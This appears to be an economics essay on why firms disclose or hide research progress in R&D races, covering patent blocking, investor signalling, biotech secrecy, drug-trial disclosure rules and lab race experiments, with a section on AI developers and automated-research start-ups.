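The America Invents Act made it easier for a laggard to block a patent, so if laggards publish to block patents, they should have published more afterward. Valentine and colleagues tested this by comparing the scientific papers that 821 companies published from 2008 to 2010 with those from 2013 to 2015. They left out 2011 and 2012, when firms knew that the change was coming.

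The study counted a company as lagging in a technology if that technology's share of the company's patents was in the bottom quarter among companies active in it. By this measure, even IBM lags in aircraft, which account for 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's. The test compares how a company's publishing changed in its lagging technologies with how it changed in its others, allowing for general trends in each company and each technology.

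In the 2024 draft, companies increased their publications in lagging technologies by 2.5% relative to other technologies. For a company that published 40 papers a year in the relevant fields, that is one more paper a year. The companies also filed fewer patents in those technologies and more often stopped filing there altogether. The published version, Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), reports the same main finding.

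Several details fit the blocking motive. The two groups of technologies had followed similar trends before the act. The increase was 9% among companies with few patents abroad and 2.2% among those with many, which makes sense because other countries already gave patents to the first to file. It was also larger where inventors often changed employers, which probably gave companies a better idea of what their rivals were doing.

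Financial constraints may also be part of the explanation. Companies with a lot of debt relative to their cash increased their publications by 3.5%, while the others showed no clear change. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2022), an earlier draft, was about financially constrained companies and did not use lagging technologies in its analysis. A company that can't afford a patent might publish an invention just to make sure it can keep using it. This is still defensive, but the company isn't necessarily trying to stop a particular leader or gain time.

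Valentine and colleagues also looked at other companies' patent applications. Among rejected applications in the affected technologies, the share for which examiners cited obviousness rose by 5 percentage points, and the share for which they cited lack of novelty rose by 1.2 points. The researchers conclude that the strategy works at least partly. However, they measure the reasons for rejections, not how many applications failed, and they don't trace any rejection to a laggard's paper. A 2.5% increase in papers also seems too small to account for the whole change.

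The act did not make companies more open in general. Valentine and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Huang and others that found companies wrote less about their research in their annual reports after the act. A vague description of a project can alert a rival without being detailed enough to block the rival's patent.

### Do AI developers publish to block patents?

AI developers have some reason to worry about each other's patents. Thompson and Kuhn find that patent races are common, particularly in information technology, and that the winners go on to do more research in the same area. Google has patented some of the basic methods of modern AI. It applied for a patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers published their paper on the design. It also owns a patent on dropout, a widely used training method. The inventors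 published that method in July 2012 and applied for the patent in December, within the American grace period.

The aim of blocking rivals' patents doesn't explain the transformer paper very well. Once Google had filed a patent application, that application could become prior art against anyone who filed later, so the paper added little protection. The dropout paper created prior art before there was an application, but its authors then sought the patent themselves.

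Some companies have promised not to make full use of their patents. Bhaskarabhatla, Deng and Liu (2024), in *Open disclosure using invention pledges*, distinguish a patent pledge, in which a firm patents an invention and then waives some of its rights, from an invention pledge, in which it publishes the invention and never seeks a patent. OpenAI made a patent pledge in its 2015 founding announcement, which promised to share any patents with the world. In 2024 the company made a narrower promise, to use its patents only defensively. If rivals believe such a pledge, they have less reason to publish to block the company's patents. But a conditional promise gives them less assurance than prior art, because a company can't take back a publication.

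A developer can also keep a method secret and rely on prior-user rights, which protect a firm that was already using an invention when someone else patented it. The America Invents Act extended these rights to most technologies. To qualify, a firm must have used the method commercially in the United States, which can include internal use, at least a year before the other firm filed for a patent or published the invention.

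This right protects a method of automating research less well than publishing does. A year is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months, so the firm's newest and most valuable methods would often not qualify. The firm would also have to prove when it began using the method, and its internal experiments may not all count as commercial use. The right applies only in the United States, while a publication works immediately and in most countries.

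But publishing gives the method to every competitor, whereas a rival's patent on it might do little harm. An outsider can't easily find out how a company trains its research agents or divides work among them, so the patent's owner might never learn that the company was using the patented method. This makes secrecy safer for methods that a company uses internally than for a chip or a drug, which a competitor can buy and examine.

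Patent blocking is therefore unlikely to explain much of what AI developers publish about automated research. To count as prior art against a method, a disclosure has to reveal technical details. Announcing that a company's research now moves twice as fast doesn't reveal how, so it doesn't stop anyone from patenting the method. If blocking were the aim, the company could publish the details anonymously in *Research Disclosure* without mentioning its lead. Anthropic did nearly the opposite when it let METR publish its broad conclusions but not most of the evidence.

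The motive is more plausible for technical papers, especially from a developer that is behind and fears that a rival will soon patent a method they are both working on. Even then, the developer may have other reasons to publish. Valentine and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Shen of companies' AI patents and papers, which found that outsiders build on what a company publishes and that the company can then build on their work. To tell the motives apart, researchers could check whether developers publish most in the areas where they trail, and whether those papers appear shortly before their rivals' patent applications.

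## Revealing progress to attract investors, partners and researchers

A firm in a research race needs money to finish the work and researchers who could take jobs elsewhere, and it may need a partner to manufacture or sell the product. Investors, researchers and partners want to know how far the firm has got before they commit themselves. Showing them creates a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until it learns what the idea is, and by then it no longer needs to pay for it.

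A patent solves this problem for a finished invention, because the buyer can read the patent but needs permission to use the invention. A firm with an intermediate result often has nothing to patent yet.

### Giving away knowledge to raise money

A firm has less to fear from investors than from a buyer of its idea, because investors don't want to use the idea themselves. But the firm often can't explain its result to potential investors without also explaining it to competitors, a problem Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980) first described in *Innovation and Communication*. If it explains nothing, it has to sell its shares for less than they are worth.

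In the full version of the model in *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983), a firm can reveal some of its knowledge to prove its quality. This lets it raise money more cheaply, but it also draws more competitors into the race.

For this to work, weaker firms must have no reason to publish the same thing. Suppose that a strong firm and a weak firm each need to raise 20 by selling shares. Once funded, the strong firm will be worth 100 and the weak firm 40. Both have worked out the first half of a new method, but only the strong firm has the second half. Investors know that half of all firms are strong, but they can't tell which. (These numbers are illustrative.)

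Publishing the first half lowers the strong firm's value only to 95, because rivals still lack the second half, but it lowers the weak firm's value to 24, because that firm has no secrets left.

| What the firm does | Shares it must sell | What a strong firm's owners keep | What a weak firm's owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, and investors assume it is average | 29% | 71 | 29 |
| Says nothing, and investors assume it is weak | 50% | 50 | 20 |
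| Publishes, and investors assume it is strong | 21% | 75 | 19 |

The weak firm could sell its shares at a much better price if it published, but publishing would reduce the company's value so much that its owners would end up with 19 instead of 20. It therefore stays silent, and investors are right to think that a firm that publishes is strong. If publishing reduced the weak firm's value only to 30, its owners would keep about 24. Weak firms would then publish too, and investors would learn nothing from a firm's decision to publish.

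Pressure from investors can make firms reveal more than is good for them. Once investors expect strong firms to publish, a strong firm that stays silent looks weak. To avoid this, it would publish even if publishing cost it almost 30. But if publishing costs more than about 9, its owners would be better off if no firm published.

A firm can avoid this by confiding in a single investor. Yosha (1995), in *Information Disclosure Costs and the Choice of Financing Source*, argues that better firms have more to lose from a leak, so they may prefer a single source of finance even when it is more expensive. In our example, if a private investor charged the strong firm an extra 3, its owners would keep 77, which is 2 more than if it published. Competitors might still guess why the firm paid extra for privacy.

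### Revealing part of an idea to sell the rest

A firm that wants to sell the idea itself faces Arrow's problem in full. In their 2002 paper *The Sale of Ideas*, James Anton and Dennis Yao consider a seller that reveals part of an idea for free. The buyer can use this part without paying, but it learns that the seller probably has more, and it may pay for the rest. Buyers are more willing to believe a seller that has money of its own, because the seller can promise to compensate them if the rest turns out to be worthless.

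Anton and Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor without money may do better to reveal the whole idea to one buyer. The buyer then has a reason to pay, because the inventor could otherwise take the idea to a competitor. This threat resembles the laggard's threat to publish, described in the previous section, and it works only if the inventor can still find a second firm that wants the idea.

In *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, Anton and Yao (2003) examine how much a firm should reveal when a competitor will see it. An innovator has patented a new product, and only the innovator knows its production cost. The patent describes a method of making the product, which can cost more than the innovator's best method. If a court declares the patent invalid, a rival can enter the market using the published method. As in Jansen's model, the disclosure helps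 the rival but also discourages it, because the rival infers that the innovator's own costs are lower still.

In equilibrium, a more efficient innovator reveals more but still keeps something back. In the simplest version of the model, it reveals half of its advantage over the least efficient innovator possible. If the least efficient innovator's cost is 10 and this innovator's is 6, it publishes a method that costs 8, and the rival can infer that its true cost is 6. The two effects on the rival again cancel when the innovator reveals half. An innovator whose true cost was 8 could publish the same method to pass as one with a cost of 6, but it would gain nothing because it would be giving away its whole advantage.

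Anton and Yao find that firms with stronger patents generally don't reveal more, even though they have less to fear from imitators. What a firm reveals affects competition only if its patent fails, so a stronger patent reduces both the benefit of impressing a rival and the danger of helping it.

Anton and Yao also give the example of the builder Frank Gilbreth, who published his system of concrete construction in 1908 to promote sales of his patented inventions.

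### When a rival's success is also good for the firm

A firm may also share knowledge because it benefits if its rival succeeds, as Gianni De Fraja showed in a 1993 paper on patent races. For example, the rival might pay the firm for a license or make a product that increases demand for the firm's own product.

In the running example from the first section, A has one breakthrough and B has none. Suppose the winner gets 100, the discount rate is 0.2 and research is free. If the loser gets nothing, A's position is worth 72 if it keeps its method secret and 45 if it shares the method with B. If the loser gets 90, A's position is worth 84 with secrecy and 86 with sharing, because the two firms together will finish sooner. A should share only if the loser gets more than about 83% of what the winner gets.

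Few firms that lose the race do that well, so this motive is more likely to apply to partners than to direct competitors. A company that supplies equipment to every firm in the race has the most to gain, since it doesn't much care which one wins.

### Publishing papers when analysts disappear

*Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim, 2023) tested whether companies publish scientific papers partly to inform investors. The study used mergers and closures of brokerage houses between 2000 and 2010. When a broker closes, its analysts stop covering certain companies, so investors know less about those companies for reasons unrelated to the companies' research. Simply comparing companies that publish a lot with other companies would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

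The companies responded by publishing more scientific papers, but did not significantly increase their earnings forecasts or patent filings. The papers also drew investors' attention, leading to more news coverage, more Google searches for the company's stock ticker, more searches on Bloomberg and more downloads from financial databases. In IESE's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* (2023), Wehrheim compares a peer-reviewed paper to an audited document, which investors can trust without being experts in the field.

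This is good evidence that companies publish partly for investors. It doesn't establish that publishing made it cheaper for them to raise money, which is the benefit in Bhattacharya and Ritter's model. The companies were also large enough for analysts to follow them. A start-up has a much greater need to prove itself to investors, but it may have only one result that rivals would want to copy.

Google has decided that publishing its research can help competitors too much. According to IESE, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in 2023 that OpenAI had followed Google's work by reading its papers and had used some of its discoveries to create ChatGPT. Google would now keep its findings to itself until it had products on the market.

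### Biotechs that now hide their science

Biotech start-ups have long had a strong reason to publicize their research. They usually lose money until they have a drug to sell, so investors can't judge them by their earnings. In July 2026, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that more of them were hiding their work because they feared that competitors, many in China, would copy it and reach human trials first.

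OODA Loop's *U.S. Biotechs Are Keeping More Secrets to Beat Copycats in China* includes an excerpt from the Journal whose main example is Breakthru Medicine, which is developing cancer drugs. Its chief executive, Steve Potts, won't pitch to venture capital firms and hasn't presented the work at academic conferences. The company takes money only from universities and a few wealthy individuals it trusts.

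Biotechs told the Journal that Chinese companies can move drugs through clinical trials as much as 50% to 70% faster than American ones, according to PharmaVoice. If rivals can copy published results that quickly, a firm loses much more by publishing. In our example, if the strong firm lost 35 instead of 5 by publishing, it would stay silent even if investors then assumed it was weak.

Fierce Biotech's *How did they get there first* describes a case that worries investors. In 2019 the Stanford researcher Irv Weissman published a paper identifying a protein called CD24 as a promising target for cancer drugs. Pheast Therapeutics, which grew out of this work, began its first human trial in April 2025, but the Shanghai company Antengene had started testing its own CD24 drug in 2023. We can't tell from these dates whether Antengene got the idea from the paper or would have pursued CD24 anyway.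 Pheast could not have avoided the problem simply by keeping its own results secret, because the paper was academic work that the company built on.

Not every company can be so secretive. PharmaVoice cites JP Morgan's view that experienced founders may be able to raise money on their track record, while most first-time founders have to reveal more. Altos Labs, which works on reversing aging, started in 2022 with $3 billion and well-known backers, and has still released few details about the treatments it is developing. Biogen recently agreed to buy RayThera for up to $1 billion. RayThera had told the public very little about its drugs, but it presumably showed Biogen more before the deal.

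Investors' expectations may also be changing. According to Capsul News' *Therapeutic Thursday* (2026), an investor at a meeting in Phoenix urged cell and gene therapy companies to guard their data. Endpoints News' *Is secrecy the solution?* describes secrecy as a tactic that US biotechs have broadly adopted. If investors come to see secrecy as sensible, a strong firm can stay silent without looking weak.

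Secrecy is hard to maintain. Dean Farmer, a patent lawyer who advises biotechs, told Fierce Biotech that competitors can learn about a company's plans from conference abstracts, trial registrations and even hiring. Farmer sometimes advises clients to file a cheap patent application on a project they intend to abandon, so that competitors pursue the wrong idea. This could also mislead investors who take patent filings as a sign of progress.

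### Researchers who want credit

Researchers often want to publish for their own reasons. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, considers scientists working through the same series of problems. A scientist who solves one can publish the solution and get the credit, but this lets the others move on to the next problem too. Hiding the solution gives the scientist a head start on the next one, at the risk of losing the credit if someone else finds and publishes it.

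To apply this to the running example, suppose A and B are scientists. Each solves the first problem at a rate of 0.5 a year and the second at a rate of 1 a year. A has solved the first, and solving the second will bring one unit of credit.

| Credit for the first problem | A's expected credit if it publishes now | A's expected credit if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
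| 2 | 2.50 | 2.17 |

If solving the first problem brings no credit, A should hide its solution, for the same reason that a firm in a patent race hides its method. If both problems bring equal credit, A does equally well by hiding or publishing. If credit is proportional to difficulty, the first problem brings twice as much credit as the second because it takes twice as long, and A should publish.

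Heesen proves that scientists will publish every result immediately if later problems never bring more credit relative to their difficulty than earlier ones. This holds for any number of scientists and problems, even if nobody knows what the others are hiding. If later problems do bring more credit relative to their difficulty, the most productive scientist has the most reason to keep results secret. For example, if two problems bring equal credit but the second takes two thirds as long to solve, a scientist who is at least twice as productive as the competition should hide the solution to the first.

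Researchers at a company get the credit for a paper they publish, while the company loses some of its advantage by helping its rivals. Researchers will therefore often want to publish more than their employer would like. But if they value publishing enough, the company can offer permission to publish as part of their compensation.

Scott Stern's 2004 paper, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether permission to publish helps companies recruit researchers, using job offers to biologists with doctorates. The best scientists tend to get more freedom and more money, so Stern compared offers made to the same person. Employers that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries, which suggests that permission to publish helps companies recruit. Companies could give this permission without revealing their latest progress, by letting researchers publish older results or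 work on less sensitive subjects.

### Recursive's first results

AI start-ups have recently raised large sums before publishing much. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business website, counts more than $3 billion invested in six months in companies working on recursive self-improvement. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the AlphaGo developer David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Jeff Dean, who had told Google's researchers to stop sharing their findings, has since co-founded Discovery Loop, which raised $1 billion in its first round.

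One of these companies, Recursive Superintelligence, has published results from its automated research system. It emerged from stealth in May 2026, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV was one of the two lead investors. Its announcement, *Recursive Superintelligence*, gives the company's approach and its founders' records at other laboratories as reasons for investing. It mentions no experimental results from the company, though investors may have seen some in private.

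The first public results came in June. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, tests it, checks the result and decides what to try next. The company reported records on three benchmarks:

- When training a small language model for five minutes on one chip, the system's solution reached the quality of an earlier automated run in about 1.3 times less time than the best public solution. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had worked on that public solution.
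- It cut the time needed to train another small model to a set standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- It wrote faster code for graphics chips, closing 18% of the remaining gap to an estimate of the best possible performance.

Recursive released material from these runs so that others could inspect and build on it. In doing so, it resembled Anton and Yao's seller, who gives away part of an idea to show that there is more. Competitors got some of the improvements the system had found, but not the system itself. Having these improvements earlier would probably have helped them little, since most apply to small models or particular pieces of code.

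Outsiders can check how well the released solutions perform, but not easily how much computing the search used or how much the company's researchers helped, so a weaker company with good engineers might produce something similar. Recursive also chose benchmarks with clear scores and quick feedback, which suit automated research particularly well. A strong result on them is only weak evidence that the system could improve a leading AI model.

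Huxiu wrote in October that no company had closed the loop of self-improvement and that even Recursive had produced no verifiable results. The second claim is too harsh if it includes the June benchmarks. But speeding up the training of small models does not yet show that a system can build a better version of itself.

The June release can't have persuaded the investors who provided the $650 million, because that money came before it. It may have been meant for later investors. In July, Recursive agreed to spend $410 million, about two thirds of what it had raised, on computing from Amazon. The company called this the smallest such deal it would sign, according to *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026). Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) praises the June results, but this is little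 evidence that they attracted capital, because Amazon is selling to Recursive in this deal, not investing in it.

The release may also help with recruitment. Recursive had only about 25 employees in July, and several of its founders are known for their published research. People who want to work with them may expect to publish too.

### Start-ups and established developers

A start-up without famous founders has fewer ways to convince investors. It has no revenue and little reputation, and it may not know an investor it can trust with its method. Publishing a result that others can check could bring it money it would not otherwise get. The best result to publish is hard for weaker companies to match but of little use to stronger ones.

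Private meetings with investors are safer, but they still carry risks in this industry. Recursive's investors include GV, the venture capital arm of Alphabet, which also owns Recursive's competitor Google DeepMind. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which sell to many other AI developers, have also invested. Both chipmakers have a reason to want Recursive to succeed, as in De Fraja's argument, but they would also gain if other developers learned to do the same research. A start-up that confides in such investors has to rely on their promises to keep its secrets.

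An established developer has less need to take this risk or to publish. Investors can look at its sales and try its models, and it can show them further evidence in confidence. It also has more to lose, because its methods work at the scale its main rivals operate at. For such a company, the extra cost of raising money privately in Yosha's argument may be small compared with the harm from helping a rival.

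This advantage shrinks if the company goes public. In the United States, Regulation FD generally prohibits listed companies from giving selected investors important information that they withhold from everyone else. A developer that wants its share price to reflect a lead in automated research must then reveal the lead to its rivals too, though it can still keep the method secret.

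## How rivals have responded to disclosed progress in drugs, patents and contests

In theory, a firm that learns of a rival's progress may slow down, speed up or wait to learn more. Much of the evidence on what firms actually do comes from drug development, where companies register many of their clinical trials in a public database and researchers can follow each drug from one trial to the next. Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials test whether it works, in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials try to confirm this in as many as 3,000. According to Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, about 10% of drugs get through all three phases and reach the market.

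### Strong competitors and weak ones

*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) examines how drug companies respond when a competitor discloses that it has started an early-phase trial. Companies learn from this that the project has reached human testing, but not whether the drug works. Using data on individual projects, Zhang found that companies invested less in a therapeutic area after a disclosure by a strong competitor in that area, and more after one by a weak competitor. The response also depended on the company's own strength and on how relevant the disclosure was to it.

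The discouragement effect can explain the response to strong competitors. The response to weak ones has two plausible explanations. A company is more likely to be able to catch up with a weak competitor, and a weak competitor's progress may be a more encouraging sign about the project, since a company that sees a weaker one succeed can expect to do at least as well.

Zhang's later paper with Shao and Wu, *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races* (2026), is the study of milestones that Ding summarizes, in which a firm's progress both encourages and deters its rivals. The running example can show how the competitor's strength affects the balance. Suppose B has to decide whether to pay for a large trial, so it cares about its overall chance of winning. B doubts that the first breakthrough is possible but has no doubts about the second. Its hazard rates are 0.5 and 1 a year, as before, and A may be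 slower or faster. (These numbers are illustrative, not from the paper.)

| A's speed compared with B's | B's chance of winning before A's breakthrough, if the goal is feasible | B's chance of winning after A's breakthrough | A's news encourages B if B had put the chance of feasibility below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 73% | 33% | 45% |
| The same | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Twice as fast | 27% | 7% | 25% |

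If B thinks the goal has a one-in-three chance of being feasible, news of a slow competitor's breakthrough raises B's overall chance of winning from 24% to 33%. The same news about a fast competitor lowers it from 9% to 7%. Zhang found the same pattern, which appears here even though both announcements are equally good evidence that the goal is feasible.

If firms disclose only when they expect to deter rivals, as in the model by Shao, Wu and Zhang, the disclosures researchers observe will overstate how much a typical disclosure would deter. The weak competitors in Zhang's study don't fit this account well, because they disclosed trials that attracted competition. They may have disclosed for other reasons, such as to be able to publish their results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not in a public registry from the start, and new registrations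 rose from about 30 a week to about 220.

Ding suggests measuring this selection by comparing how rivals respond to voluntary and legally required disclosures. The comparison works only if the law changed for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Even then, a company that has to publish its results may run different tests.

Another difficulty is that a company and its competitors read the same scientific journals. If a new discovery makes an area more promising, a weak competitor may start a trial and the company may increase its investment, without either responding to the other. This could explain some of the encouragement in Zhang's data, but it is less likely to explain why companies cut back after a strong competitor's disclosure.

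### The same mechanism or the same market

Cunningham and colleagues come closer to separating the encouraging and discouraging effects of a rival's success. They distinguish between drugs with a similar mechanism of action, which work in the body in much the same way, and drugs in the same therapeutic class, which are more likely to compete for the same patients. A success should encourage a company whose drug has a similar mechanism and discourage one that wants to sell to the same patients.

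The table gives the change in the probability that a company starts a Phase 2 trial when the number of related trials with a given result rises by one standard deviation.

| Result of other Phase 2 trials | Similar mechanism | Same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 percentage points | −1.08 percentage points |
| More failures | −1.17 percentage points | +1.86 percentage points |

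All four results have the sign that theory predicts. A general rise in research funding could explain why trials in a field become more common, but not why a competitor's success has opposite effects on companies with different kinds of related drug. The table is therefore better evidence of discouragement than a single negative effect would be. However, a company that stays out of one class may simply be spending its money on another.

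Krieger's 2021 study found that drug companies became more than twice as likely to drop a project after a competitor gave up on one that addressed the same disease with the same technology. Having one competitor fewer should have made them more willing to continue, so they apparently cared more about the bad news in the competitor's exit. Because Krieger compared projects before and after a competitor's exit, the result could also reflect other bad news that reached both companies at about the same time.

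Drug companies may also pay too much attention to their rivals. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of more than 9,000 drug projects at the 15 largest companies over 17 years. It concludes that companies watch their rivals' early investments and tests closely, but that only a demonstration that a drug works in patients is worth heeding. If so, the start of an early trial may deter or encourage competitors more than it should.

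### A rule that made companies report failures

Changes in US law have gradually let drug companies see more of each other's work. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), competitors could once see little more than when a trial started or ended, until a 2007 law gave them access to detailed results. But regulators did little to enforce the law. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that only 39.5% of covered trials reported results within a year. The law also exempted trials of drugs that had not won approval, which included most of the failures.

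In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closed this gap with a regulation called the Final Rule, which required companies to report the results of most trials within a year of completion, whether or not the FDA had approved the drug. Cunningham and colleagues used two commercial databases to measure the rule's effect on Phase 2 trials.

| Phase 2 trials run by companies | Reported within two years, 2010–2016 | Reported within two years, 2017–2019 |
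|---|---|---|
| All trials | 68% | 78% |
| Successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful or inconclusive trials | 60% | 75% |

In the first year after a trial ended, companies reported results at similar rates before and after the rule took effect. The rates diverged at the deadline, when companies released results from a large batch of failed trials. This timing is good evidence that the rule caused the change.

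The figures for 2010 to 2016 fit Akcigit and Liu's prediction that firms hide dead ends. But before the rule, universities and other sponsors outside industry reported only about 20% of their Phase 2 trials within two years, compared with about 60% after it. These sponsors have much less reason to hide failures from competitors, so companies may also have left some failures unreported to avoid the paperwork.

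Even before the rule, competitors could infer something from a lack of published results. If a third of completed Phase 2 trials succeed, the reporting rates imply that a trial with no published results after two years had about an 84% chance of having failed. The rule therefore gave competitors some results they could have guessed, but sooner and in much more detail.

### Waiting for a competitor's results

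Drug trials became slower after the 2017 disclosure rule. The median length of a Phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. Before the rule, companies followed nearly 70% of Phase 1 trials with another trial within a year, but afterwards they did so for less than 50%. Companies also ran their cancer trials at fewer hospitals and clinics. The average number of sites active two years into a Phase 2 trial fell from about eight to fewer than four.

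Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting to learn from each other. Suppose that a trial costs 20, has a 30% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. A company that starts now can expect a profit of 10. If a competitor's trial of a similar drug succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 65%. If it fails, the company's chance falls to 15%, and it can save the cost of the trial. (These numbers are illustrative.)

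A company that waits for the competitor's result can therefore expect a profit of 13.5, or about 12.2 if the delay reduces the value of profits by 10%. If the competitor never publishes, waiting is worth only 9. Waiting is better than starting at once if the competitor is more than about 32% likely to publish.

However, neither company learns anything if both wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, each starts its trial immediately with a probability that makes the other indifferent between starting and waiting. This probability is 47% if companies publish 68% of their results, and 41% if they publish 78%. More disclosure makes waiting more attractive, so fewer trials start early.

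Companies may also wait for a competitor's result even when it has no bearing on whether their own drug works. If the market has room for only one product, a company may want to know whether the competitor has failed before it spends money on a trial. More disclosure encourages this kind of delay too. Both kinds of delay may make patients wait longer for a drug, and Cunningham and colleagues show that such delays can make full disclosure worse for society than partial disclosure.

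Most of the evidence for a slowdown compares trials before and after 2017, so other changes could have contributed. Trials may have become more expensive or more complicated. An international guideline on running them also changed at about the same time, though Cunningham and colleagues think that change is unlikely to have had such a large effect.

The study's best evidence that drug companies wait for others' results comes from finished trials with unreported results. Companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial of their own when there were many such trials of related drugs. This was true only from 2017, when companies could expect the results to appear soon. A general rise in costs would not produce this pattern.

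A competitor's success can also make a company more secretive. Kao (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report its own trial results, though some firms may have stopped reporting because they had lost interest in a project that now had to compete with an approved drug. In Kocourek's race, too, a firm never reveals a breakthrough after its rival has done so.

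### Announcing a pending patent

Research on patents mostly examines when firms choose to disclose, which is evidence of how they expect rivals to respond but not of how rivals actually respond. For instance, a US patent applicant can ask the patent office to publish its application before the usual eighteen months have passed. Glaeser and Landsman (2021), in *Deterrent Disclosure*, found that applicants in more competitive industries disclosed their inventions earlier. This suggests they expected disclosure to deter competitors more than help them.

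Angenendt and Ganglmair study an announcement that reveals even less, a press release about a pending patent application. In their model, firm A may have developed a better technology and applied for a patent on it. Firm B has to decide whether to develop its own version.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has the technology. If A has nothing, a successful project will give B an advantage worth 60. If A does have it, B can take out a license for 50, so success is worth having only because it may save B the fee. B saves it if A's patent is valid and B's version does not infringe it. If the chance of this is 40%, success is worth 20 to B. (These numbers are illustrative.)

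A's announcement therefore cuts the value of success from as much as 60 to 20. It also makes B more confident of succeeding, by an amount that depends on how similar the two firms' research is.

| The firms' research | B's chance of success if A has nothing | B's chance of success if A has the technology | B's expected gain if A says nothing | B's expected gain if A announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
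| Not very similar | 40% | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Very similar | 10% | 90% | 12 | 18 |

If the project costs 15, A's announcement makes B abandon it when their research is not very similar. When their research is very similar, the announcement makes B start a project it would not otherwise have tried.

The announcement also affects how much A earns while the patent office is considering the application. If the firms compete on quantity, B responds as in Jansen's model by producing less, which helps A. If they compete on price, B cuts its price, which hurts A. Earlier models considered only these effects, so they predicted that firms would disclose when competing on quantity and stay quiet when competing on price.

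Angenendt and Ganglmair find exceptions in both directions. When the firms' research is not very similar, A will announce even if price competition costs it up to 12, because it expects to lose that much in license fees if B goes ahead. When their research is very similar, A may stay silent even though the news would help its sales, because the news would also prompt B to compete with its technology.

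Researchers tested the model using US firms' press releases about patent filings. They classified industries by whether firms respond to a more aggressive competitor by retreating or by fighting back, and used the similarity of firms' products as a proxy for how similar their research was. As predicted, firms issued more of these press releases in industries where competitors tend to retreat and where research is less similar.

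This agrees well with the drug studies, where companies with similar drugs found each other's successes encouraging. But firms with similar products don't always do similar research, and the data don't include any rival's decision to start or abandon a project. Firms may also announce patents to impress customers or investors. Angenendt and Ganglmair rule out start-up funding as an explanation for ProPhotonix's press release because the company dates from 1951, but an old company could still issue a press release to raise its share price.

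Valentine and colleagues' evidence that lagging firms published more after the America Invents Act is likewise mainly about the firm that discloses. Kim and Valentine (2021), whom Angenendt and Ganglmair cite, looked at both sides of disclosure under the earlier reform that introduced the eighteen-month rule, and found that the effect on a firm's innovation depended on whether it gained more from seeing others' applications than it lost by revealing its own.

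### Races in the laboratory

In company data, the firm that is ahead may also be better managed or better funded. Experimenters can avoid this confound by choosing who starts ahead. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people compete in pairs in 470 races. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, players could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both bought points, each got an extra point to represent a knowledge spillover. Players could always see each other's scores.

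This race involves no luck. In equilibrium, a player at least two points behind should give up immediately, and the leader should then continue at the cheaper speed. Players who are level should both buy two points every round.

| Position at the start of a round | Points bought in equilibrium | Average bought in long races | Average bought in short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
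| Ahead | 1, if ahead by at least two | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if behind by at least two | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Followers slowed down, but many kept paying for points even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Leaders also worked harder than they needed to, perhaps because their opponents had not given up.

Followers became easier to discourage with practice. Among people who played the long races first, followers' average purchases fell from 1.10 points a round in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second. Among those who played the short races first, the average fell from 0.97 to 0.59. Executives with long experience of research races might therefore respond more strongly than these players did at first, although the players ran ten races in two hours and executives seldom get such concentrated practice.

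These averages probably exaggerate the effect of being behind, because a player who prefers not to spend money will soon fall behind. The same problem affects Kassab and Xie's finding about spillovers. Players bought more points after a round in which they had received the extra point, and followers responded most. But players received the extra point only if both had just bought points, and someone who invests in one round is likely to invest in the next, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the spillover.

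In the earlier experiment on Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than followers. Progress in that experiment depended partly on luck, so a follower had a better reason to continue. Kassab and Xie also cite a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition led tied players to invest more and trailing players to invest less.

The players in Kassab and Xie's experiment could not hide their progress. Their behavior therefore shows how people respond to a lead they can see, but not whether a leader would choose to reveal one or what a follower would infer from silence.

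### Sharing solutions and sharing scores

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested compulsory disclosure in a real programming contest, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. Harvard Medical School needed a better algorithm for a genomics problem, and 733 programmers from the online platform TopCoder signed up. In one group of 245, everyone could see and reuse each solution as soon as someone submitted it. In another group of 244, programmers could not share anything during the contest. A third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Each group competed for $6,000.

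With immediate disclosure, there were 26% fewer active participants and 56% fewer submissions than with secrecy. But participants who could see each other's solutions often studied them, and their results improved steadily until many were close to the best. Those who worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches and spent considerable effort on poor ones.

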